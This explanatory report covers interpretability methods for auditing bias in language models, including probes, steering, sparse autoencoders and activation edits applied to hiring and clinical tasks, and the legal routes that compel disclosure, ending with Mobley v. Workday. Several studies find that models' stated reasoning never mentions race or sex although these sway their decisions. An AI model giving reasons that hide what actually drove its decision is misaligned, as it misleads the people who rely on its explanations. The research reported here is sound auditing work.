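Researchers can also train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a trait from the model's activations. If a probe identifies the sex of 95% of new applicants, the activations contain that information. But the model may use it only to write "Dear Ms Shah" at the top of a letter, so a successful probe is weak evidence of discrimination.

A causal test changes the activations and checks whether the decision changes too. The most common version, called steering, adds a multiple of the direction:

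h′ = h + α × d

Here h is the original activations, d is the direction and α is the strength of the push. If pushing the activations for CVs towards the women's average turns acceptances into rejections, the direction can affect hiring decisions.

### When the most active part is not the cause

Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, found a case where a correlation alone would have been misleading. They gave three models sentences from clinical notes that mentioned a patient's language or country but not their race, and asked whether the patient was White, Black or Asian. Llama 3.1 8B labelled 395 of 537 White patients as Asian.

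Hu and colleagues had already used probes to find neurons, the individual units in a layer, that were associated with each group. Some of the "Asian" neurons corresponded to explicit words such as "Asian", and others to indirect cues such as country names. Forcing the explicit-word neurons to strongly negative values corrected about 80% of Llama's mistakes, far more than doing the same to the indirect-cue neurons. The indirect-cue neurons had looked like the cause because they were active when Llama made its mistakes and the explicit-word neurons were not.

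Even this result has two possible explanations. The researchers chose neurons from the last four layers because those neurons promote words such as "Asian". Suppressing them may have corrected the model's inference, or it may only have stopped the model from giving that answer. Strong interventions can also damage a model. At the highest strength, Qwen 2.5 7B gave no usable label for 63% of the patients it had originally misclassified.

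### A latent linked to Black patients

Probes and directions require researchers to name a trait in advance. A sparse autoencoder instead produces a long list of possible concepts for them to look through. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain how it works. A second network converts a model's activations x into a longer list of numbers z, called latents, and then tries to rebuild x from them. One version of the training makes this sum as small as possible:

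‖x̂ − x‖² + λ × ‖z‖₁

The first term measures the difference between the rebuilt activations x̂ and the originals. The second adds up the sizes of the latents, so training discourages the network from using many at once. Because the network uses only a few latents for any piece of text, each tends to stand for a single concept. Researchers then label a latent, usually with the help of another language model, by looking at the text that activates it most.

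Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, applied this method to two sizes of Google's Gemma 2. They looked for the latents that best predicted whether a hospital discharge summary was for a Black or a White patient. Only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race. The best latent had an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger. It was active on "African American" and on conditions more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. It was also active on "incarceration", gunshot wounds and cocaine use.

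Ahsan and Wallace tested whether this latent affected the models' judgements by strengthening it while the models read 500 summaries. They asked the models whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of patients judged to be at risk rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Strengthening latents for White patients changed the share by −1 and +9 points, so the effect did not come merely from disturbing the models.

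The models named the patient's race when told to, but it did not appear in any of their reasoning. In one case, the smaller model changed its answer from no to yes and cited the patient's stress, anxiety and medication.

The experiment is good evidence that the models associate Black patients with violence, but it does not measure how often that association changes an answer in ordinary use. Ahsan and Wallace chose the strength of the push to get a high rate of "yes" answers without much loss of fluency, so the figures measure the latent's effect under a deliberately strong push.

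Removing the latent helped in a simple task. The researchers asked the models to invent patients with a given condition and counted how many were Black.

| Condition | Model | No change | Instruction to avoid stereotypes | Latent removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | Smaller | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | Smaller | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | Larger | 99% | 84% | 73% |

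Removing the race-related latents helped much less with realistic tasks, such as judging from a hospital summary whether a patient was at risk of one of these conditions or deciding whether to give pain relief. All five tests showed a difference by race before any intervention. The largest was for fibroids, where calling the patient African American multiplied the odds of a "yes" by about 1.7. Removing the latents had no effect in three tests and only a slight effect in the other two. A plain instruction not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four of the five, although it overcorrected in the cocaine test.

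Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race is more entangled with medical concepts in realistic notes. If so, removing everything related to race could also remove information a doctor needs.

### Equal decisions with unequal activations

A model can pass a matched test while its activations still differ by race. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave Gemma 3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. The model approved 27.27% of the applications with White names and 27.13% of those with Black names. It approved only the White-named applicant in 12 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 10 pairs.

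The average difference between the two versions' activations nevertheless grew from layer to layer until the last, where it shrank to almost nothing. Tripathy and Buckmann took 32 approved applicants with White names and pushed their activations towards the average for Black names. Doing this in some middle layers turned nearly all the approvals into rejections. Pushing the activations of applicants with Black names towards the White average had much less effect. As a check, the researchers also built directions from pairs of names associated with the same race, and pushing activations along these changed far fewer decisions.

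Steering had different effects in other models. It was most effective on applicants with Black names in Qwen 2.5 14B and produced no reliable reversals in Llama 3.1 8B, so a bank could not assume that a finding about one model applied to another.

In the middle layers, the researchers had to add 40 times the average difference between the two versions to flip nearly all the approvals. Changing a name adds that difference about once, and doing so left the approval rates practically equal. The experiment therefore shows that the model contains information about race that could change its decisions, but gives no evidence that this information was changing them under the original prompt.

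A direction can also represent a judgement about the applicant. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) built a direction for expertise by comparing activations for sentences such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic" with those for statements of long experience. Steering three models along this direction changed how many of 111 CVs they accepted.

| Model | Pushed towards novice | No steering | Pushed towards expert |
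|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

In a separate task, Fuentes and Mueller found that the expertise score shifted when users asking work-related questions mentioned their race, sex or income. For example, Gemma 2 2B's score was higher for White and Black users than for Hispanic and Asian ones. Yet the reading level of the answers hardly varied with race or sex. Fuentes and Mueller also showed that a strong push along the same direction changes hiring decisions, but they did not show that a shift as small as the one caused by a name is enough to change a decision.

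### Steering as an audit

*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) turns steering into a measurement that an auditor can repeat. The auditor removes any explicit mention of sex from an application and moves the model's activations to a neutral point. The auditor then shifts them by different amounts, from −1 (the masculine end) to +1 (the feminine end), and records the model's output each time. The sensitivity score is the slope of a straight line fitted to these outputs. A score close to zero means the output barely depends on the masculine–feminine direction.

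On a credit-scoring task, changing the stated sex altered Llama 3.1 8B's predictions by less than one percentage point, but steering gave a score of about five points, with men more likely to be rated a bad risk. Both methods mostly found little bias on admissions and medical questions, so steering does not always indicate bias.

The results for criminal trials are harder to interpret. The models read a defendant's words and decided whether to convict. Cyberey and colleagues built a direction for race from texts in African American and mainstream English. Pushing the models towards the Black end of this direction raised conviction rates in all four. But when the prompt stated the defendant's race, all four convicted Black defendants less often than White ones. For Saul-7B, a model trained on legal text, the gap was 14.7 points.

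Cyberey and colleagues point out that a second direction, built from different texts, also raised conviction rates, whereas changing the prompt gave inconsistent results. Both methods could still be right, since models may be more careful when a prompt names a race than when they infer it from dialect. The direction may also contain something besides race, such as informality or social class. Saul-7B's score fell from 19.7 to 4.6 with the second direction, so an auditor should build directions from several sources of text before relying on the size of the result.

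### Company details bring the gaps back

Models that look fair in a simple test can discriminate when the prompt resembles one an employer would really use. For *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) took 111 real CVs from information technology and changed the names to signal race and sex. They tested commercial models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and four models whose weights anyone can download. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, which ranged from a short reminder that discrimination is illegal to a long statement about equal opportunity.

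With a simple prompt, the gaps in interview rates were close to zero. The researchers then added the employer's name, the location of the job and text from the company's careers page. With details from Meta, the gap between Black and White candidates in Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 to 11 points. In the three commercial models it reached 6 to 9 points. Across all the tests, gaps reached 12 points when averaged over the four instructions and 15 points under individual ones. The gaps consistently favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

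Small changes to the prompt had effects that an employer could hardly have predicted. The racial gap disappeared when the commercial models had to write brief reasoning before answering, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

Karvonen and Marks suspected that phrases about diversity from Meta's careers page caused the gaps, but gaps of a similar size remained after they deleted those phrases. The same preferences appeared when they used details from General Motors and Palantir. Later hiring audits found preferences in the same direction in most recent models, although the cause remains unclear.

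A keyword search and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or sex in the stated reasoning. Karvonen and Marks also checked 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's name and pronouns changed, and found no mention there either. In one pair, the model accepted Tamika Williams, and its stated reason was that her government experience was transferable. It rejected Todd Baker, whose CV was otherwise identical, and one stated reason was that he lacked experience at a modern technology company.

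Removing names would not have solved the problem. The researchers added a line to anonymous CVs saying that the candidate belonged to a college's alumni network. The models favoured candidates linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. The colleges are in the same cities and have broadly similar standing, but their names could still suggest differences other than race.

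### Editing the activations

Karvonen and Marks then tried to remove the models' access to race and sex by moving every application to the midpoint between the groups:

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Here v is the list of activations, u is the direction for the trait, v · u is the projection, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' average projections.

In the insurer's example, the averages along u are 3 for men and −1 for women, so the midpoint is b = (3 − 1) / 2 = 1. The CV with activations of (2.4, 7) has a projection of 2.4, which is 1.4 above the midpoint. The edit subtracts 1.4 along u and leaves (1, 7). It gives every other CV a projection of 1 too, whatever the applicant's sex, and doesn't change the second number.

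A simpler edit would set the projection to zero. In this example, that would place every applicant nearer to the women's average than to the men's. In a real model both groups' averages may be far from zero, and the edit could then produce activations unlike any the model normally computes. In preliminary tests, zeroing the directions badly damaged the Gemma 3 models.

The researchers used an artificial dataset rather than the CVs to find the directions for race and sex, then applied the edit at every layer to every piece of text. The gaps usually fell below 1 point and always below 2.5 points. The edit also reduced the gap between colleges. Since the directions came from data about race and sex, this suggests that the models had inferred race from the college name and were not responding only to prestige.

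The table shows the costs. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the acceptance rates come from prompts with company details.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92% | 79.82% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.67% | 75.19% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.29% | 76.18% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.19% | 69.48% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

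Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to correcting bias, but that is unlikely to fully explain the change in Gemma 3 12B. Closing a 12-point gap by raising the less favoured group would add six points to the overall rate. Doing this for both race and sex would add at most 12 points, but the rate rose by 13.5, so the edit probably also made the model less strict. An employer would need to reset its cut-off and check that the edited model still selects the better candidates. Neither the gap nor a general-knowledge test can establish this.

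This success seems to conflict with the weak results on clinical notes, where an ordinary instruction worked better than changing the model's internals. One likely reason is that Ahsan and Wallace removed a handful of latents, mostly in a single layer, while Karvonen and Marks edited whole directions throughout the model. The tasks also differ, in that race is more closely connected to medical history than to IT experience. Running both methods on the same model and tasks would separate these explanations.

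An edit along one direction can also leave information about the trait elsewhere. Suppose half the men have a projection of −2 and half of +2, while every woman has a projection of 0. Both groups average 0, so comparing averages finds no direction to edit, but squaring the projection identifies everyone's sex. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) addresses such patterns and tests an edit by training new classifiers on the altered activations, one to recover the protected trait and another to check that the information needed for the task remains. An employer could run the same tests before relying on an edit.

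### What post-training changes inside

A comparison of base and finished models suggests that post-training strengthened these preferences. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) studied 29 models and 177 occupations in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*. The finished models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than others.

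In ten pairs of base and finished models, post-training increased the advantages for women and Black candidates about fivefold and the disability penalty about two and a half times. The weight given to qualifications also grew, by a factor of 3.4 to 4.5, because the base models had hardly distinguished between candidates. Much of the change may therefore reflect a general increase in how sharply the models distinguished between candidates. But the advantages for women and Black candidates grew faster than the weight on qualifications, so a general increase doesn't seem to explain all of the change.

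Wang and colleagues also compared the models' activations. In Olmo 3 32B, whose training data are public, post-training changed how much each trait's representation contributed to the decision. By the last layer, the contribution had shifted towards hiring women (+0.267) and Black candidates (+0.440), and slightly against hiring disabled candidates (−0.083). In the safety part of the post-training data, examples that argued for equal standing were 34% less common for disability than for gender, and 40% less common than for race.

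This explanation of the disability penalty is plausible, but it rests on a correlation between the data and the model. The researchers did not retrain Olmo with more examples about disability, which would have tested the explanation directly.

### Labels and concepts nobody looked for

A latent's label is someone's interpretation of the text that activates it, and it may be wrong. Ahsan and Wallace found a latent publicly labelled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" that was often active on descriptions of heart-valve replacements. An auditor who searched a list of labels for medical concepts would have missed it. Ahsan and Wallace relabelled the latents using hospital notes, and an employer would need to check labels against CVs.

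A sparse autoencoder can also miss a concept. Tripathy and Buckmann found no latent that clearly stood for race in the four layers they searched, although steering by race had a large effect in the same model. Race may have been spread across many latents, or the autoencoder may have been too small to isolate it.

Peng and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to measuring known ones. They cite a comparison on 113 tasks in which classifiers trained on the autoencoders' latents did no better than classifiers trained on the original activations. An auditor who already suspects racial bias should therefore start with a probe and a causal test, and use a sparse autoencoder to look for factors not yet considered.

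In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) developed a way to search for unknown concepts by comparing two models. They trained one network on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, reserving some latents for each model and the rest for concepts that both share. Without specifying political concepts in advance, they found a Qwen latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and a Llama latent for American exceptionalism. Strengthening the Llama latent produced claims of American superiority, and steering the Qwen latent switched censorship of sensitive Chinese topics on or off.

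In artificial tests with known answers, the method found more of the real differences than earlier versions did, but it usually reported more false ones too. It is also designed to find differences between two models, so if both undervalue people with employment gaps, that assumption will end up among the shared latents, where anyone comparing the models is unlikely to notice it.

Researchers can sometimes trace a model's assumptions back to its training text. For *GPT and Prejudice*, Mahran and Simbeck (2025) trained a small model on 37 novels by ten women, including Jane Austen and the Brontës. They used sparse autoencoders to look for eleven themes in the model, such as marriage, class and duty, and found the most stable patterns around gender and kinship. But they had chosen the themes in advance, and the results are correlations between latents and short prompts. Commercial developers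 seldom publish their training text, so outsiders can rarely trace a commercial model's assumptions this way.

Nearly all these methods require the model's weights, or at least access to its activations. Karvonen and Marks could measure the gaps in GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini by sending them CVs, but they could edit only the four models with public weights. An employer that uses a commercial model over the internet can likewise test its answers and change the prompt, but has to rely on the developer to inspect or edit the activations, unless it switches to a model it can run itself.

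## Who can make a company open its model

Most of the methods described so far need something from the company, such as its model's weights, its records of past applicants or permission to submit thousands of test cases. Researchers usually depend on the company's goodwill for these. The law can compel a company to provide them, but each legal route gives different information to different people.

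| Legal route | Who receives the information | What it can reveal | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for one decision | The person affected | Which of their data counted, and what would have changed the result | How the model treats everyone else |
| Published audit | Anyone | Selection-rate ratios for certain groups | Why the groups differ, and whether the tool picks good candidates |
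| Regulator's inspection | Officials bound to secrecy | Documents, data and sometimes code | Details the public could check |
| Evidence in a lawsuit | The parties, their experts and the court | Settings, records and testimony relevant to the claim | Anything that nobody recorded |

The applicant the insurer rejected could use the first route to learn that an employment gap kept them from getting an interview, but not that the model passes men more often than women.

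### Secrecy as a business decision

Much of the opacity in commercial AI results from companies' own choices, though they often present it as a property of the technology. The insurer's vendor chose to keep a short formula secret. A bank that uses boosted trees instead of a readable model to gain 0.002 of AUC has chosen a model its customers can't read. Cofone and Strandburg analyse opacity as a principal-agent problem, in which one party acts for another and knows more than they do. The better-informed party may have good reasons to keep its advantage.

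A company can reply that its model is a trade secret. Under EU law, a trade secret is information that is not generally known, has commercial value because it is secret, and has an owner who takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The weights of a model that cost millions to train fit this definition well. A competitor who obtained them could offer the same product without paying for the training.

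The reply is weaker for the facts that matter most to a rejected applicant. A rival would gain little from learning that the insurer's score predicts a manager's rating after one year. Companies also worry that applicants will tailor their CVs. But an applicant who earns a certificate after learning that it adds 0.8 has presumably done what the insurer wanted. The worry is more serious for inputs that people can fake easily, such as particular words in a CV.

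Courts can also put a secretive company at a disadvantage without ordering disclosure. In the 1989 Danfoss case, the EU's Court of Justice considered a pay system that employees could not understand. It held that if women earned less on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer had to prove that the system did not discriminate. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights followed similar reasoning when it ruled against Meta over job adverts. But this approach first requires figures that show a disparity, and a single applicant rarely has them.

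### A refused phone contract in Vienna

The leading European ruling on explanations began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a poor risk. She asked for an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which entitles people subject to certain automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

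Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and it sent her a score. The score showed very good credit, although the assessment behind the refusal had found the opposite. An Austrian court ruled that the company owed her a better explanation. When she tried to enforce that ruling, Vienna's city authorities decided that the company had already done enough, even though it had told her nothing new.

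The court that heard her challenge appointed an expert, who listed what she would need:

- the personal data that the company used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value she received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value
- scores that the same rule produced in the six months before and after hers

The last item would let her check the explanation. If people with the same data had received different scores, the company could not have been using the rule it described.

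In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice confirmed that people subject to automated decisions have a genuine right to an explanation. However complex the model, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. A formula alone is not enough, nor is a detailed account of every step, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The court suggested that telling people how far different data would have changed the result may be sufficient.

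That suggestion describes a counterfactual explanation, such as telling the insurer's applicant that they would have passed without the employment gap. The court said the right exists mainly so that people can contest decisions, but, as Freiesleben and colleagues argue, counterfactuals often give weak grounds for doing so. This one would help an applicant who never had a gap find the error in their file, but not someone whose file is correct and who thinks the insurer shouldn't count gaps.

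Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if disclosure would reveal a business secret, and the Court of Justice ruled that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the individual may see.

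The ruling takes the decision about secrecy away from the company, which is probably its most important practical effect. It doesn't guarantee that the individual sees the formula. The Court of Justice also left the customer's case for the national court to settle, according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

The right also covers only decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, so a company can argue that a recruiter made the final choice. The Court of Justice limited this argument in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives the score relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to a hiring vendor whose clients nearly always follow its scores, but applicants would need evidence of how recruiters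 use the scores.

### What the AI Act adds, and when

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some decisions that a human makes with a model's help. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Annex III of the act lists high-risk systems, including those for recruitment, targeted job adverts, managing workers, checking creditworthiness and triaging emergency patients.

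Article 86 of the EU AI Act places the duty to explain on the organisation that uses the system. An insurer that bought its model would have to explain the model's role in a decision, but might know only the score and the vendor's description of the model. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so the GDPR remains the main route for fully automated decisions.

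The EU has postponed much of the law that would support such requests. Regulation 2026/1744, published on 24 July 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026), amended the AI Act, and the changes took effect on 27 July (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The main duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, in Chapter III of the act, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. In *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, the Slovenian regulator AKOS gives the same start date for systems listed in Annex III.

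Article 86 is in a different chapter, so the postponement doesn't obviously cover it. But the right to an explanation depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules for classifying systems are in Chapter III. Someone who relied on Article 86 before December 2027 could expect a dispute about whether it applied yet. Chapter III also contains the duty to tell people that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them, and without that notice many people won't know they could ask for an explanation.

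Regulators can see more than individuals can. A data protection authority can already demand all the information it needs to do its work. Under the AI Act, market surveillance authorities, which check products for compliance, can obtain a high-risk system's documentation and the data used to train and test it. They can also ask for the source code, but only if they need it to assess compliance and tests based on the documentation and data have proved insufficient.

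The amendments also make some checks easier because, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), they extend the legal basis for processing personal data to detect certain biases. To compare selection rates by ethnicity, for example, a European employer needs to know or estimate people's ethnicity, which the GDPR treats as especially sensitive data.

### The Justice Department's opinion on disparate impact

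In the United States, disparate-impact law has given employers the strongest reason to examine their hiring tools and keep evidence that they work. On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on legal questions, concluded that the EEOC's version of this law is unconstitutional. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the office's opinion, argues that employers who fear liability for unequal results will make decisions by race to avoid those results.

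Its main example is New Haven, Connecticut, where White firefighters did better than others in a promotion exam. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact claim, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that doing so was itself discrimination. The opinion concludes that disparate-impact law can only be a way of finding practices that are likely to involve intentional discrimination. It sets three limits:

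- **Justification:** An employer needs to show only that a practice is a rational way of serving a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and similar requirements are presumptively related to the job.
- **Cause:** The person suing must identify a specific practice and show that it caused the gap, beginning with plausible factual allegations in the complaint.
- **Alternative:** They must also prove that another practice would have less impact and work equally well, taking cost into account.

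The opinion also calls the EEOC's validation rules unlawful. It counts 34 "essential" items of documentation in the rules for a study that compares test scores with job performance. The EEOC's December vote to rescind its selection standards followed from the same view of the law.

Under the Guidelines, the insurer needed evidence that low scorers handle claims worse, but under the opinion it would be enough that avoiding people with employment gaps is a reasonable way to choose staff. A rejected woman would have to show that the gap input caused the difference between men and women, and that a model without it would predict just as well. She could hardly do either without the vendor's model and data, but she would have to make a plausible case about the cause before a court ordered the vendor to hand them over.

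The opinion's constitutional concern has some support in a 2015 housing case, where the Supreme Court warned that liability based on a statistical gap alone would raise serious constitutional questions. But Title VII doesn't impose liability for a gap alone, since it lets the employer justify the practice. In 1991 Congress also placed the burden of proving that justification on employers, which is hard to reconcile with a presumption in their favour.

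The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion also has to account for *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the 1971 case in which the Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact under Title VII. The court held that a lack of discriminatory intent did not excuse the employer's tests. The office argues that there was still a serious risk of intentional discrimination, because the company had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. It describes the facts fairly, but the Supreme Court did not make its rule depend on them.

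A rule based on likely intent also works poorly for machine-learning models. The insurer's formula puts women at a disadvantage, though nobody intended it to. If only likely intent counts, an employer that never checks its model may be safer than one that checks, finds a gap and keeps the model anyway.

The opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind courts. Private plaintiffs can still sue under the statute, and states can enforce their own laws. Title VII could also help people challenge opaque models, because a court may treat a whole decision process as one practice if the plaintiff shows that its elements can't be separated for analysis. The opinion does not affect age claims, because they arise under a different statute and the Constitution treats age differently from race.

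### The reasons a lender must give

In the US, a private employer generally doesn't have to tell applicants why it rejected them, but a lender does. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

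The official commentary to Regulation B describes two acceptable ways of finding these reasons in a scoring system. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who just passed, or with the average among all applicants. The choice can change the answer. Suppose a lender adds points for credit history and income:

| | Credit history | Income |
|---|---|---|
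| Refused applicant | 10 | 12 |
| Average of all applicants | 20 | 18 |
| Average of those who just passed | 14 | 20 |

Compared with all applicants, one rejected applicant is ten points short on credit history and six on income, so credit history is the main reason. Compared with those who narrowly passed, the same applicant is four points short on credit history and eight on income, so income is the main reason. A notice giving either reason would be lawful. SHAP has the same weakness, because its results also depend on the comparison group.

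A notice of this kind can reveal an error or suggest what to improve, but it doesn't show whether a factor is a proxy for race. Regulation B used to cover that question through its disparate-impact provisions, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has since removed. Lenders still may not treat people differently because of race, and disparate-impact claims remain possible under the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans. States can also act, as Massachusetts did against Earnest, and their investigations can make a model's inputs public.

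### Disclosure laws in states and cities

Colorado's 2024 AI law would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to assess the impact of high-risk systems. The state has replaced it with a law focused on disclosure, whose duties begin in January 2027. Applicants can learn from a notice that a model was used in a decision, which many people now have no way of knowing. The earlier law went further because it would have made companies look for discrimination even if no one complained.

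Since 1 October 2026, employers in Connecticut can't use AI as a defence against a discrimination claim, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). However, this rule alone doesn't give the applicant access to the software.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires an employer that uses an automated tool to help decide whom to hire or promote to have an independent auditor test the tool every year and to publish a summary of the results. The auditor calculates selection-rate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. Enforcement began in July 2023, and Mills reports that penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

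The law sets no minimum ratio, so the insurer could comply by publishing its ratio of 0.75 and continuing to use the tool. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability. It can also combine data from several employers that use the same tool, which may hide problems at any one of them, as the overall figures did in the pymetrics records.

The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. Outsiders can't tell whether an employer that publishes nothing is breaking the law or has concluded that it is exempt.

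The city has done little to check whether companies comply with the law. Its consumer and worker protection department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. In a December 2025 audit of the department's enforcement, the New York State Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years, which is unsurprising because applicants seldom know that a tool has assessed them. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about these tools went to the wrong place.

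### Mobley v. Workday

A major US lawsuit over hiring software shows how much a court can make a company disclose, and how long that takes. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using its AI tools and that every one rejected him, some within hours (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026, summarising Reuters' reporting).

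The plaintiffs allege that Workday's AI learns from employers' existing workforces and so can reproduce their biases, which Workday disputes. They also argue that Mobley's CV could have indicated his race because it lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college. Karvonen and Marks found that the language models they tested favoured candidates linked to such colleges, but they did not test Workday's tools.

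Workday sells software to employers and isn't the employer itself, but in 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to continue on the theory that it could be liable as their agent. She rejected the claim that Workday had intended to discriminate, which left the claim of disparate impact.

On 16 May 2025, the judge provisionally allowed people aged 40 or over to join a collective action against Workday under the federal age discrimination law. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that the plaintiffs had to clear only a "low bar" at this stage. Workday objected that its tools could affect applicants differently at different employers. *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025), from Law and the Workplace, reports the court's reply that the applicants shared an injury because each had lost the chance to compete on equal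 terms. Workday told the court that employers using its software had rejected 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period.

A ruling on 22 June 2026 widened the case. Lin held that California's anti-discrimination law can apply to applicants and jobs outside the state because Workday allegedly took part in unlawful conduct from its California headquarters, according to *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal. She also let the plaintiffs pursue a claim that the software screens out disabled people through "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment, which illness may cause. Such gaps also lower women's scores at the insurer. Workday says the claims are false, that its technology looks only at qualifications, and that it tests its products for harm to protected groups.

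In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent nationwide classes. Workday answered on 10 November with two filings, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes in detail. One opposes the classes, and the other asks the court to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. The dispute concerns three features:

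- **Candidate Skills Match** compares a CV with a job posting. The court's order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* explains that employers see the result as a grade, such as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low".
- **Spotlight** measures how well an application matches a vacancy.
- **Fetch** finds past applicants whom a recruiter might consider.

Workday argues that these features have too little in common for one trial. Two different companies built them and trained them on different data, and each customer chooses whether to switch them on and how to configure them. Workday calls itself a vendor that "made none of the decisions" at issue, and says a court would have to judge job by job whether it acted as an employer's agent.

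This argument has some merit, because a "low" grade does more harm at an employer that interviews only "strong" candidates than at one that ignores the grades. But it also shows how neither company could end up being held responsible. An applicant needs evidence from the vendor about how the model works and from the employer about how its recruiters used it, and few people could afford to sue hundreds of employers separately to get it.

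In its motion on the age collective, Workday makes a more basic objection. Members must show that Workday's AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened them, and Workday says there is "no evidence" that this happened to the overwhelming majority of those who joined. It also points out that plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

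That last comparison is weaker than it sounds because people join a lawsuit of this kind after employers turn them down, so their accounts will consist of rejections whether or not the software had any effect. Suppose that employers using a feature interview 15% of younger applicants and 10% of older ones, while employers without it interview 15% and 14%. The ratio of older to younger applicants' interview rates would be 0.67 with the feature and 0.93 without it, but the older people who joined the case would report rejections from both groups of employers. A useful test would compare interview rates by age for all applicants, preferably at the same employers before and after they switched the feature on.

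The plaintiffs may not be able to run that test. Workday says their expert did not analyse age because the data Workday handed over contain no ages, and that the expert gave no opinion on what caused the rejections. If so, after more than three years of litigation the plaintiffs still lack the records their age claim needs most. They might be able to estimate ages from graduation dates, but many older applicants leave those off their CVs.

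These are all Workday's arguments, and the court has not ruled on them. Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. The age claim also faces a legal question, since some federal appeals courts have held that job applicants cannot sue for disparate impact under the age discrimination law. In April 2026, the two sides finished arguing over whether an appeals court should consider that question early, according to Mealey's *Workday, AI Hiring Plaintiffs Dispute Need For Immediate Appeal* (2026).

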